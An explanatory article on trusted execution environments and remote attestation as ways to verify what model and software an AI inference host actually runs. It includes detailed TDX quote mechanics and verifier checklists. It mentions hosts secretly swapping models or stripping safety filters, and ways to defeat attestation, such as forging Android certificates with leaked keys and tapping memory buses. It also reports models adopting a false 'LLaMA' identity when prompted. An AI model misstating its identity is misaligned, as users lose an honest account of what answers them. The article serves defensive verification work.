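# Trusted execution environments on commodity hardware: what self-auditing containers can and cannot attest about running code

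## What does it mean for a computer to prove what it is running?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor in which code runs shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Through remote attestation, the processor can also sign a statement of what it loaded into that region, and someone far away can check the signature. Most phones contain a TEE, which guards data such as the face template that unlocks the screen. Intel and AMD have since built larger TEEs into their server processors, and Nvidia into its GPUs, and cloud companies sell the result as confidential computing. All of this is commodity hardware, meaning it is sold to the mass market, unlike the smart cards and security modules that exist mainly to protect keys.

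AI services have given the technology a new use. A user types a question into an app, the app sends this prompt to a machine that belongs to someone else, and an answer comes back under the name of an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone may download and run. The machine may be a server in a hosting company's racks. It may also be a stranger's laptop. Darkbloom, a network run by the company Eigen Labs, sends prompts to Macs whose owners have "full root access and physical custody of the hardware", in the words of its own documentation. Either way the user holds a piece of text and a label, and has only the operator's word that the two belong together. (The operator is whoever runs the machine and controls its host software.)

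### What could be false

A host may serve a different model from the one it advertises. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) put 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. Parikh then compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they were sold as. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4. It also identified itself as Gemma in two of three tries, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Within a week the endpoint had disappeared from the marketplace.

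A host may also run the named model with weights that differ slightly from the published ones. Hosts often quantize a model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from the output of their quantized versions. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, roughly the same as guessing.

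A model with genuine weights may still receive different instructions through its system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens (word fragments) after sending Grok 4.7 a one-line question, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. The serving software can also affect a model's performance. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored ten percentage points lower on a set of school mathematics problems under Ollama, a popular program for running models, than under the reference software.

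A host can also remove or replace the safety filter, the separate check that blocks dangerous requests and answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared the official services of several AI companies with "shadow APIs", resellers that do not document where their answers come from. Harmfulness scores at the resellers ranged from slightly below the official value to nearly twice it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints also failed a test of model identity, so it is hard to tell whether a changed filter or a changed model caused the differences. The host may also keep a copy of the prompt, which leaves no trace in the answer.

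Large customers are not much better placed. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing models, could not verify whether a closed model's answers came from the model alone or from extra processing around it. It also warned that some of its hosts might be serving lower-precision versions of models without disclosing it.

Testing from outside catches some of this, but it works on averages over many requests, and the user wants to know about one answer. *API-TAIL* (2026), from researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, studied a host that sends only a fraction of its traffic to a cheaper model, which no single response can reveal. With 200 requests and one in ten swapped, its test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never caught it. Tests can also wrongly flag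 honest hosts. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a system prompt made two earlier tests reject the genuine model 67% and 53% of the time. Their own test, which looks at which software tools a model picks, reduced that to 7%. None of these methods can detect whether the host is keeping a log.

### Why a self-report needs something beneath it

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues tried this on three non-LLaMA models after giving them a system prompt with the sentence "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". The models generally gave the false identity. Even without such a prompt, questions about size or quantization got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

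A more serious check relies on the software around the model. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash of a weights file therefore identifies that exact file, and a quantized copy has a different hash. Suppose the server program hashes its own code and the weights and sends the hashes with every answer, and the user finds that they match the published values.

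A server that reports its own hashes doesn't prove what it is running, because the right hashes are public and the operator can write a program that prints them while running a cheap model. Adding a separate checker that inspects the server program from outside doesn't help either, because the checker reads files through the operating system. An operator who has modified the operating system can show the checker the genuine file while running another.

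Packaging the software differently only moves the problem. A container bundles an application with its libraries and settings so it runs the same way everywhere, but it uses the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), and whoever controls that kernel can read and change everything in the container. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, running on simulated hardware, but the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines, can ordinarily read all their memory. Below the hypervisor is the firmware that started the computer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) traces these layers down to code in a small read-only memory on the processor, which runs unconditionally at power-on.

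The regress has to end at a component that the operator cannot rewrite, called a root of trust. In a TEE, the root is part of the processor. It hashes software as the processor loads it and stores the hash, called the measurement, in a register that the measured software cannot overwrite.

The chip signs the measurement with a private key so that the user can check that it arrived unchanged. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The user also needs to know that the key belongs to a genuine chip, since the operator could generate their own key pair. The chip maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. In practice, this is a chain of certificates, each certifying the next key, that starts from a root key the chip maker publishes and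 the user's software already knows.

For this to work, the operator must not have access to the private key, and the hardware must fill in the hash. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, explains that code in the TEE can request a signature on a message of its choosing, but the hardware adds the measurements it took when it created the TEE. If the key signed any measurement the operator supplied, the signature would be no better than the printed hashes.

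"Prove" is used loosely here. A signed measurement is evidence from a device, and it is only as trustworthy as the device and its maker. Computations can also be proved mathematically, without trusting a chip, but such proofs are very slow to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which proving one run of a network with about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute. Llama 4 Maverick has hundreds of billions of parameters. For models of ordinary size, the practical choice today is between hardware attestation and the operator's word.

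### Isolation and attestation

A TEE provides two services, isolation and attestation. Isolation prevents the layers below the protected code, which would normally see and control everything above them, from reading or altering what it is doing. Current server processors do this largely by encrypting memory with keys that no software can reach. The protected unit can be a single process, called an enclave, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In attestation, the TEE produces evidence, a signed report containing the measurements, and a remote party checks it.

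Even people who mainly want privacy need attestation. Allen and colleagues describe a user who sends a medical question over an encrypted channel into a perfectly isolated environment, where the program forwards every prompt to an insurance company. The insurer gets the question even though nobody has broken the isolation. As Gloria Z says, "you can't have privacy without integrity", where integrity means that the code is running unaltered. Attestation is also needed to rule out each of the falsehoods above, because a user who doesn't know which program received the prompt doesn't know whether it keeps logs, or which filter and system prompt it applies.

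A self-auditing container is a packaged application whose startup code measures the application's image, settings and data and has the result included in hardware-signed evidence. The term is descriptive and does not name a standard or a product. "Self-auditing" is only partly accurate, because something else must measure the startup code before it runs. Otherwise, the operator could replace both the startup code and the application it measures. Gloria Z describes such a design from Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference. A small boot program runs first inside a confidential virtual machine, enforces a configuration file that the launch measurement already covers, collects evidence from the attached GPUs, and appends the outcome to the report that the hardware signs.

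### The parties

Every such arrangement has five roles. The chip maker builds the processor and certifies its keys. The operator runs the machine. The software author writes what goes into the TEE and publishes the measurement that a genuine copy should produce. The verifier checks the evidence against that measurement, and the relying party acts on the result. In the running example, the relying party is the user, who is deciding whether to send a prompt or believe an answer, and the verifier is probably code in the user's app.

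One organisation often fills several roles. In the cloud service that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues use as their example, the cloud company is the operator and so part of the adversary. It is also a software author, because it supplies some of the code inside the TEE, such as the guest kernel and the software that starts containers, and the user has to trust that code. On Darkbloom, the Mac's owner is the operator, Apple certifies the device, and Eigen Labs' coordinating server checks each Mac before sending it work. The attestation data is public, so a user can repeat the check, but a user who doesn't is relying on Eigen Labs.

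The chip maker is the one party that users must trust no matter how much they check. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE.

### Three kinds of attacker

How much the evidence is worth depends on who might try to falsify it. The mildest case is a remote intruder who has no rights on the machine and attacks it over the network while the operator is honest. This roughly matches the traditional Linux threat model, which Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes as attackers in user programs plus a limited set of outsiders who reach the kernel through the network or a few hardware ports. Attestation helps a little here, since an intruder who replaces the server program on disk changes its measurement at the next start, but one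 who exploits a bug in the running program leaves the measurement unchanged.

A much stronger attacker is an operator with full software control, who can rewrite the host operating system and the hypervisor, start and stop the TEE at will, and choose all of its external input. TEEs are meant to prevent such an operator from reading the protected memory, changing the code there without changing the measurement, or forging the evidence. The operator can still refuse to run the service or run it badly. Several attacks have defeated these protections with software alone, mostly through flaws that the chip makers could patch.

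The hardest attacker to defend against is the machine's owner, who has tools, time and unsupervised physical access. Makers of embedded devices have long had to assume such an attacker, and MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists the difference in adversary as one of two critical differences between confidential computing and embedded systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) divides threats into those in scope and those out of scope. The consortium, an industry body, aims to make attacking the platform during execution not worth the cost. Intel and AMD both class physical tapping of the memory connection as out of scope, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. In 2025 researchers extracted attestation signing keys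 that way with about $1,000 of equipment.

A rack server and a stranger's laptop differ mainly in who can physically attack the machine. With the server, the user can hope that locked cages and cameras keep out anyone who would probe the hardware on a workbench, leaving a dishonest employee as the main physical worry. The laptop's owner can probe it whenever he likes. Darkbloom concedes that its design leaves one attack open, probing the memory chips in the processor package. The Ritual engineer is more critical, because the Macs rely on the operating system's protections to keep the owner out, rather than on hardware memory encryption. He considers this comparable to trusting a hardened Linux container to withstand its host.

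### Three claims that people run together

The same essay separates three claims that discussions of TEEs tend to merge: that the code is isolated, that it is the code the measurement identifies, and that whoever has physical control of the machine can be trusted. Each can be true without the others. The program that forwards prompts to an insurer is isolated, but it is not the program the user wanted. A computer can accurately measure everything it starts but lack memory encryption, so an administrator can read the prompts afterwards. A machine can also be isolated and correctly measured while its owner attacks the hardware by soldering wires to it.

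This merging appears in respected sources. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but Intel and AMD decline to promise that protection against a tapped memory bus. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more careful. It wants remote attestation to show that a workload is genuine and the release of sensitive data to depend on that result, but it concludes that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

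Ordinary evidence does not establish custody, meaning who holds the machine. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start from, and the Ritual engineer notes that anyone can boot the same file on suitable Intel hardware in a basement. The resulting evidence looks exactly like evidence from a Google data centre, because the chip maker's signature covers the processor and the measurements but not the machine's location. To establish custody, the user needs a custody endorsement, which is a separate signed statement from someone in a position to know who holds the machine.

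## How does remote attestation work, step by step?

Suppose a user's app is about to send a prompt to a server whose processor supports Intel's TDX. The server must first build the confidential virtual machine, record what it loaded and sign the record. Someone must then check the signed record before the app sends the prompt.

### The extend rule

A measurement register holds a single hash (48 bytes long in TDX), but a computer loads many pieces of software as it starts. To fit them all into one register, the hardware never lets software write a value there directly. Software can only extend the register, and the hardware then computes

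new register = H(old register || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero. Intel (2025) gives this rule in its specification of the TDX module, with SHA-384 as the hash function, and models it on the registers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version. Each step multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the component's number, and keeps the last two digits. The firmware's number is 12, the kernel's is 35 and the configuration's is 58.

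| What the machine loads, in order | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, kernel 35, configuration 58 | 12 | 19 | 91 |
| Firmware 12, modified kernel 36, configuration 58 | 12 | 20 | 98 |
| Firmware 12, configuration 58, kernel 35 | 12 | 42 | 29 |

Changing the kernel changes every value from that point on, even though the configuration is the same. Swapping the order of the same components gives a third result. A verifier who expects 91 and sees 98 knows that something differs, but not what. Machines therefore usually send a log of the individual hashes along with the register. The verifier reruns the rule over the log and accepts the log only if the final result matches the signed value, so the log needs no signature of its own.

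An operator who loaded kernel 36 could defeat the toy rule by next loading a component numbered 51, which would bring the register back to 91. The real rule uses SHA-384, so the operator would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is not practical.

Each program also has to measure the next one before starting it. In RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example in which read-only code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. A malicious kernel can extend the register with any value it likes, but by then the register already includes the kernel's own hash.

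### From power-on to a local report

When the server starts, the processor loads and measures the TDX module, Intel software that runs in its own processor mode and stands between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. The hypervisor then builds the virtual machine (the guest) by adding pages of memory. For each page, the module adds the address to a running hash. On a separate command, it also adds the contents, 256 bytes at a time. The hypervisor may skip measuring the contents of a page that the guest will wipe anyway, but this changes the hash. When the build is complete, the module fixes the final hash in a register called MRTD. The hypervisor can build any guest, but it can't give one guest the MRTD of another.

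MRTD usually covers little more than the guest's virtual firmware. The guest's own software adds measurements of what loads afterwards to four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. According to Intel's manual for its attestation libraries (2023), the virtual firmware conventionally fills the first two, and the operating system and later programs fill the others. In enclaive's *Attestation Report*, RTMR0 holds configuration data and RTMR1 holds the kernel with its boot parameters. Umbra, a project whose client software checks TDX evidence, documents a different layout, with the bootloader and kernel in RTMR0 and a hash of the file that lists the containers in RTMR2. The hardware enforces neither layout, so the verifier has to know which one the software author chose.

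The guest now requests a report from the module and passes along 64 bytes of its own choosing. These are the main fields that the module and the processor put together:

| Field | What it holds | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Module information | Measurement and version of the TDX module, with the version at the guest's creation and the current one | Processor and module |
| ATTRIBUTES | Settings such as debug mode | Hypervisor, at creation |
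| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Identifiers for the configuration and the owner | Hypervisor, at creation |
| MRTD | Hash of the guest's initial memory | Module, during the build |
| RTMR0–RTMR3 | Hashes of what loaded later | Guest software, through the extend rule |
| SERVTD_HASH | Hash identifying any attached service machines | Module |
| REPORTDATA | 64 free bytes | Guest software |

The module copies the identifiers from the hypervisor without measuring them, and they are useful only when a verifier compares them with expected values. Service machines are helper virtual machines that the hypervisor can attach without the guest's approval. Intel currently supports only one kind, which handles moving a guest to another server.

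The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only the processor has that key, so only software on the same machine can have the report checked.

### From the report to a signed quote

To make the report useful outside the server, the guest sends it to a quoting enclave, an SGX enclave that normally comes from Intel and runs on the same server. The operator controls the software that carries the report and can drop it, but any alteration would be detected when the quoting enclave has the processor check the report's authentication code. If the check succeeds, the enclave signs the report's contents with its attestation key. The signed result, called a quote, is the evidence.

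The attestation key does not come from the factory. The quoting enclave generates it on the server and produces a local report containing a hash of the public half. A second Intel enclave verifies that this report came from the same machine. It then derives a private key from the processor, the provisioning certification key (PCK), and signs the quoting enclave's report with it. Intel certifies the public half of the PCK through an intermediate authority under its root. The full chain is:

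Intel root → Intel intermediate authority → PCK → attestation key → quote

Intel knows that the PCK belongs to real hardware because the operator has to register the server. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the server's firmware prepares a manifest of its processors at first boot, and Intel's registration service uses the manifest to check that they are genuine. The operator has to register the server again after replacing a processor. On some newer platforms, a quoting virtual machine replaces the quoting enclave, and a security engine in the hardware certifies the virtual machine's key.

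A genuine processor may still have known vulnerabilities, so the quote also includes security version numbers, which Intel raises when it fixes a flaw in a component. The PCK also depends on these numbers. A server can use a PCK for its own patch level or a lower one, so it can't sign as if it had patches it lacks.

The verifier compares these numbers with a list signed by Intel to get a status. In Intel's *Platform TCB*, "UpToDate" means the server has the latest patches and no known advisories apply, while "OutOfDate" means patches are missing. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the patches are installed but the protected software also needs to change, and "ConfigurationNeeded" means the hardware settings do. For example, Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" for some SGX vulnerabilities if hyper-threading, which runs two threads on one processor core, is on.

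Rejecting every server not rated "UpToDate" would exclude many legitimate ones, because cloud companies need time to patch their fleets. One of Intel's sample policies therefore accepts an out-of-date server as long as its patch level is less than seven months old. Whoever sets the verifier's policy makes this judgement about risk on the user's behalf.

An "UpToDate" result also doesn't guarantee that a server has Intel's latest security patches. A moderator on Intel's forum explained (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*) that Intel's service provides "standard" verification data by default, which appears 12 months after the "early" version. A server without the patch for a flaw that Intel fixed ten months ago can therefore pass as up to date. To check against the current data, a verifier has to request the early version.

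### How AMD SEV-SNP, SGX and TPMs differ

Attestation for AMD's SEV-SNP is similar to TDX's, in that the relying party receives a signed report of boot measurements and checks it with the vendor's certificates (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). AMD needs no quoting enclave, because a small security processor inside the chip measures the guest's initial memory and signs the report itself. The report has a launch measurement but no equivalent of the RTMRs, so developers either put the hashes of the kernel and its settings into the initial memory, where the launch measurement covers them, or add a virtual TPM to the guest.

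An SGX measurement covers the initial pages of the program in the enclave. The report also identifies the key that signed the program, so a verifier can accept any program from a given author.

A TPM signs registers that follow the same extend rule, but it doesn't measure anything. Birkholz and colleagues point out that some other component has to supply every value, so a TPM quote is only as trustworthy as that component. The TPM also doesn't isolate the software it reports on.

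### Nonces and keys

A quote's signature stays valid forever, so an operator could save a quote from when the server ran the approved software, then replace the software and keep sending the old quote. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the guest places it in the report data. A quote containing the nonce must have been created after the verifier generated the nonce.

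The nonce shows that the quote was signed recently, but the measurements in it may date from a start-up weeks earlier. The software can also change just after the quote is signed. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to a nonce. One is a signed timestamp, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. The other is an identifier that a third party sends at intervals to everyone involved. This lets many users share one quote but dates it less precisely.

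The operator could forward a real, fresh quote with correct measurements but supply his own encryption key, which would let him read the prompt. To prevent this, the guest generates a key pair inside the TEE and includes a hash of the public key in the quote's report data. The app receives the public key along with the quote, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the report data. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt to that key, and the operator sees only ciphertext.

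The nonce and the key have to share 64 bytes, so the guest can hash them together with SHA-512, which produces a 64-byte output. The app knows both values and can repeat the calculation. Umbra does something similar with the nonce and a value tied to the encrypted connection.

This works only if the user accepts the measured code. The guest's software fills in the report data, so a program the operator wrote could insert the hash of any key, including one whose private half the operator keeps. The key alone also doesn't rule out every way of relaying evidence from elsewhere.

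### Who checks, and when

RFC 9334 calls the server's TEE the attester and the software author a reference value provider. Intel is an endorser because it vouches, through its certificates, for the attester's ability to sign evidence. The verifier's verdict is an attestation result, and the user's app, which receives it, is the relying party.

One of the two arrangements Birkholz and colleagues distinguish is the background-check model, in which the server gives its evidence to the app and the app forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer might check a candidate's references. The app and the verifier can be the same program, as in Umbra's client.

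In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to each user who connects. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft that has since expired, defined such a result for TDX as a signed web token. The app then needs only the verifier's public key and can ignore Intel's formats and version lists.

The passport model is easier for a small app, and one appraisal serves many users. But the user depends on a policy that someone else applied earlier, so the result needs its own protection against replay. The choice of verifier matters even more. If the operator runs the verifier, the user is back to trusting the operator, even though the result is signed. An app can ask the verifier to attest itself first, but someone must still check that evidence.

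### Releasing a secret only after attestation

The owner of a secret can withhold the decryption key until the evidence passes. RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted AI model inside a device. The manufacturer sends the key only if the device's protected environment passes attestation, so a customer who owns the device still cannot read the model.

Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* follows this process through Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines:

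1. The guest starts from a measured image. An agent inside it requests the key to an encrypted container from a server called a key broker.
2. The broker answers with a challenge, and the agent returns hardware-signed evidence.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to a verifier, which compares it with the reference values.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker fetches the key, encrypts it to a public key that the TEE backs, and sends it.
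5. The guest downloads the container, decrypts it and starts it.

This is the background-check model, with the broker as the relying party. The operator can still start a modified guest, but that guest won't receive the key. In this design, the evidence covers the guest but not the container's contents.

Schambach and colleagues object that attesting the whole virtual machine does not protect against an insider who administers Kubernetes, the software that many cloud companies use to manage containers. Kubernetes lets an administrator open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read whatever secrets it holds, even though the measurements are still correct. In their system, a module in the guest's kernel measures the AI application itself, and a separate service releases keys only to that application. They also disable memory dumps, which would otherwise give the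 administrator another way to read those secrets.

Encrypting a prompt to an attested key works the same way on a smaller scale, with the prompt as the secret. In both cases the check has to come first, because the secret can't be taken back once the machine has received it.

### What the verifier must check

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the relying party: the signature must lead back to the chip maker, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh. A TDX server requires a more detailed version of these checks, and Intel's standard library performs only some of them. The library checks the certificates, the signatures, the quoting enclave and the version status. It does not compare MRTD or the RTMRs with reference values, and it leaves the debug setting and the report data for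 the caller to check, according to Intel's manual. An operator who runs his own logging program in a TDX guest on a patched server will therefore get a quote that passes all the library's checks.

| Check | False conclusion if the verifier skips it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Intel's root, and none is on a revocation list | "A genuine processor signed this," when the operator made the key or Intel has revoked the certificate |
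| The signature on the quote is valid | "These are the values the hardware reported," when someone edited them on the way |
| The quoting enclave is an approved one | "The signer checked the report first," when another enclave signs anything it receives |
| The version status is acceptable under current data | "The isolation holds," when the server has a hole that Intel has already fixed |
| Debug mode is off | "The operator can't see inside," when the guest is open to inspection |
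| MRTD matches its reference value | "The approved firmware started this guest," when the operator built a different one |
| The RTMRs match their reference values | "The approved system is running," when the approved firmware started another kernel |
| Host-set identifiers, security attributes and service machines are as expected | "The guest has the approved set-up," when the hypervisor chose another |
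| The nonce is the one the verifier sent | "The server runs this now," when the quote dates from before a change |
| The report data contains the hash of the key in use | "Only the TEE can read my prompt," when the operator holds the private key |

The verifier's own software can also have flaws. Intel (2026) disclosed in August that versions 1.14 to 1.23 of its TDX attestation software could leave out security-relevant information when checking a quote, and fixed this in version 1.24. In a forum notice, Intel also warned that the library's list of security advisories for a server may be incomplete, although the status itself is accurate. A verifier that rejects servers based on particular advisories in that list could therefore accept a server it should reject.

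## What trusted hardware does a consumer machine contain?

A laptop or gaming PC can almost never isolate a whole virtual machine and sign a report about it, as the TDX server described above can. Consumer machines contain trusted hardware, but most of it protects keys or small programs, and AI models are much larger. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, and the software that runs it usually needs the GPU too.

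### Processors and graphics cards

Intel added a TEE called SGX to its Core processors for ordinary PCs in 2015 and removed it a few generations later. On the company's forum, Intel's customer support confirmed that the 11th-generation desktop chips lack SGX, replying to a customer who knew of only two or three desktop programs that used it. Intel (2025) lists SGX among the "no longer supported" technologies in the datasheet for the 12th generation. Without SGX, licensed programs such as PowerDVD could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on the newer chips, according to Wikipedia's *Software Guard Extensions*. SGX had helped keep films' decryption keys from the PC's owner, and an AI user would want similar protection on a stranger's machine.

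Intel's list of SGX processors now contains only Xeon models, which are mostly for servers, although Intel notes that the list may omit older chips. Bringing SGX back to small chips wouldn't be enough to protect a model. Intel gives a maximum enclave memory of 512 MB for the Xeon E, an entry-level server processor, and 512 GB for the Xeon 6. The 16 GB model would need more than 30 times the Xeon E's limit.

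Intel has never offered TDX on its Core line. Its compatibility table lists a few third-generation Xeons and more of the later generations. It also lists the Xeon W, a workstation chip, so a private buyer could own a TDX machine. According to Intel, TDX, which shields a guest from its host and reports on it, builds on hardware virtualization and memory encryption with multiple keys. The datasheet that Intel (2026) published in May for the Core Series 3, a family of PC processors, lists both of those features but not TDX or SGX.

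AMD makes a similar division. It lists SEV features by generation of its EPYC server processors, with attestation first appearing in the 7003 series as part of SEV-SNP. The list includes no consumer Ryzen chips.

Some client chips do encrypt their memory, but this is a much weaker protection. It prevents someone who removes or taps the memory modules from reading them, but the operating system can still read everything. AMD's version, TSME, worked on consumer Ryzen chips for years until a firmware update disabled it, according to The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*. A Linux user noticed in April 2026, when an auditing tool started listing his memory encryption as "Not supported". His motherboard's manufacturer, MSI, then tested a consumer Ryzen and a Ryzen PRO on the same board with the same firmware, and only the PRO encrypted its memory. AMD said that TSME is only for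 PRO processors. The BIOS menu on consumer machines still offers the setting, but it does nothing, so even an honest owner can be wrong about what a machine protects.

A protected processor is also not enough if the model runs on an unprotected GPU. Nvidia offers a confidential mode on data-centre GPUs, but not on its GeForce gaming cards. The GPUs listed in Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* are the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine built for AI, has a GPU from the Blackwell generation, which the company advertises as supporting confidential computing. But according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the Spark does not support it, and this limitation is specific to its GB10 chip.

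### The TPM and Windows enclaves

Nearly every recent PC has a TPM, because Windows 11 requires one. It may be a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware, as in Intel's Platform Trust Technology. The manufacturer certifies a key unique to each TPM, and a verifier can link the signature on a TPM quote to that key. The verifier is often an employer deciding whether to let a laptop join the company network. It learns from the quote which firmware and bootloader started the PC and whether Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software, was on. The TPM can also withhold a key unless its registers have the expected values, and Windows uses this to protect the disk encryption key.

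A TPM quote could show an AI user that a stranger's PC had started an approved version of Linux. The kernel could also hash each program before running it and extend a TPM register with the hash, so the quote would cover the program that serves the model. But a TPM doesn't isolate programs, so the PC's owner can log in as administrator and read the user's prompt from that program's memory, and every measurement will still be correct.

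Windows can add some isolation through its hypervisor. Virtualization-based security (VBS) divides the machine into two levels, with ordinary Windows in the lower and a small secure kernel in the upper. A VBS enclave is a piece of a program whose memory belongs to the upper level, where neither an administrator nor the Windows kernel can read it. Microsoft uses one for Recall, which stores searchable screenshots of the user's activity. An enclave can also request a signed report of its identity, and the TPM's record of the boot lets a verifier check which hypervisor was running.

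VBS enclaves run on ordinary PCs because they need no special memory encryption. But Microsoft's hypervisor becomes part of the trusted computing base, and someone who taps the memory modules may find the enclave's contents in plaintext. Enclave code can call only a small set of Windows functions and can't use the GPU directly, so enclaves suit keys and small amounts of sensitive data better than a large model.

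### Apple devices

Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside the main chip of iPhones and recent Macs. It runs only Apple's software and developers cannot load programs into it, so despite its name it is not an enclave in the SGX sense. An app can ask the Secure Enclave to create a key and sign data with it, and the private key never leaves the processor. Apple offers two services that let a remote party rely on such keys.

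The first, App Attest, is for app developers. An app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple attests that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and an unmodified copy of the app. The developer's server checks this attestation once. The app then signs its important requests with the key. Each signed request, called an assertion, includes a counter that lets the server detect replays. App Attest came to the Mac only this year, with macOS 27.

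Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) presents the service as a defence against fraud, such as falsified quiz results and game cheats. It advises developers to assess the risk before blocking a device that fails. Apple also gives developers an approximate count of the keys attested for a device in the past 30 days. A high count can reveal a compromised device that is obtaining attestations for others.

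The second service, Managed Device Attestation, is for organisations that manage a fleet of devices. Apple signs a certificate that includes the device's serial number, and the organisation's management server can check that the device is real Apple hardware.

Neither service puts the app inside a TEE. An app that holds an attested key still runs under macOS or iOS, and it relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory.

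### Android phones

Most Android phones use Arm TrustZone, which splits the processor between a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The phone maker decides what runs in the secure world. An ordinary app can't install code there, but it can use a service called KeyMint to create and use keys. Some phones also have StrongBox, a separate security chip that creates and uses keys with more assurance.

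To have a key attested, the app supplies a challenge, which works like the nonce in a TDX quote. The phone returns a certificate for the new key, with a chain leading to a root key that Google publishes. The certificate includes the challenge and shows whether the key is in the TEE or StrongBox. It also shows whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, which people do to install a modified operating system.

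*Aegon* (2026) proposes using this system for AI agents on phones. An agent would sign a receipt with an attested key whenever it accessed a publisher's content. The receipt would show that a key in a genuine phone had signed it, but not which agent or model was running, because StrongBox protects only the key.

Few apps have used key attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested it for 0.98% of the keys they created. Even so, its use had grown since January 2021, when a scan of 112,886 apps found only five that used it.

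Banking apps and games may refuse to run on a phone with an unlocked bootloader, which gives people who modify their phones good reason to defeat the check. One way is to use an attestation key that has leaked from another phone. Software on the modified phone intercepts the app's request and returns a certificate signed with the leaked key, describing a locked and unmodified phone. Hobbyists have circulated tools for this since at least 2024. The signature is valid, so the verifier can't detect the forgery until someone reports the leak.

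Google's remedy is a public list of revoked keys. A verifier that checks the list will reject new certificates from those keys. But in *Aegon*'s design, receipts that a publisher's system accepted before the revocation stay valid, including any forged ones.

On older phones, revocation also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Android required phone makers to install the same attestation key in at least 100,000 phones, so that the key couldn't identify any one of them. A single leak compromised the whole batch, and revoking the key made every phone in it fail attestation. Under Google's newer system, the factory records only a public key for each phone, and Google's servers later issue short-lived certificates over the internet. This system was optional in Android 12 and became mandatory for new devices with Android 13.

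The secure world has also had flaws. In 2022 Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool of Tel Aviv University showed that an attacker who controlled Android could extract hardware-protected keys from Samsung's flagship Galaxy phones because of the way the secure world's software encrypted them. The flaw affected an estimated 100 million phones, and Samsung had issued patches in 2021.

Some newer phones have something closer to a confidential virtual machine. Since Android 13, a small hypervisor has been able to run protected virtual machines whose memory the rest of Android, including its kernel, cannot read. One of these could hold a small AI model, but Android generally reserves the feature for software that comes with the phone, so an outside developer can't simply ship a model inside one.

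| Device | What it can attest | Usual verifier | Can it isolate a large AI model from the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a TPM | Firmware and software that started the machine | Employer or service provider | No |
| Windows PC with VBS enclaves | Identity of a small piece of a program | Software developer | No |
| PC with a GeForce card | Nothing about work on the GPU | None | No |
| iPhone or Mac | A key, the genuine device and the app that holds the key | App developer or employer | No, the operating system isolates the app |
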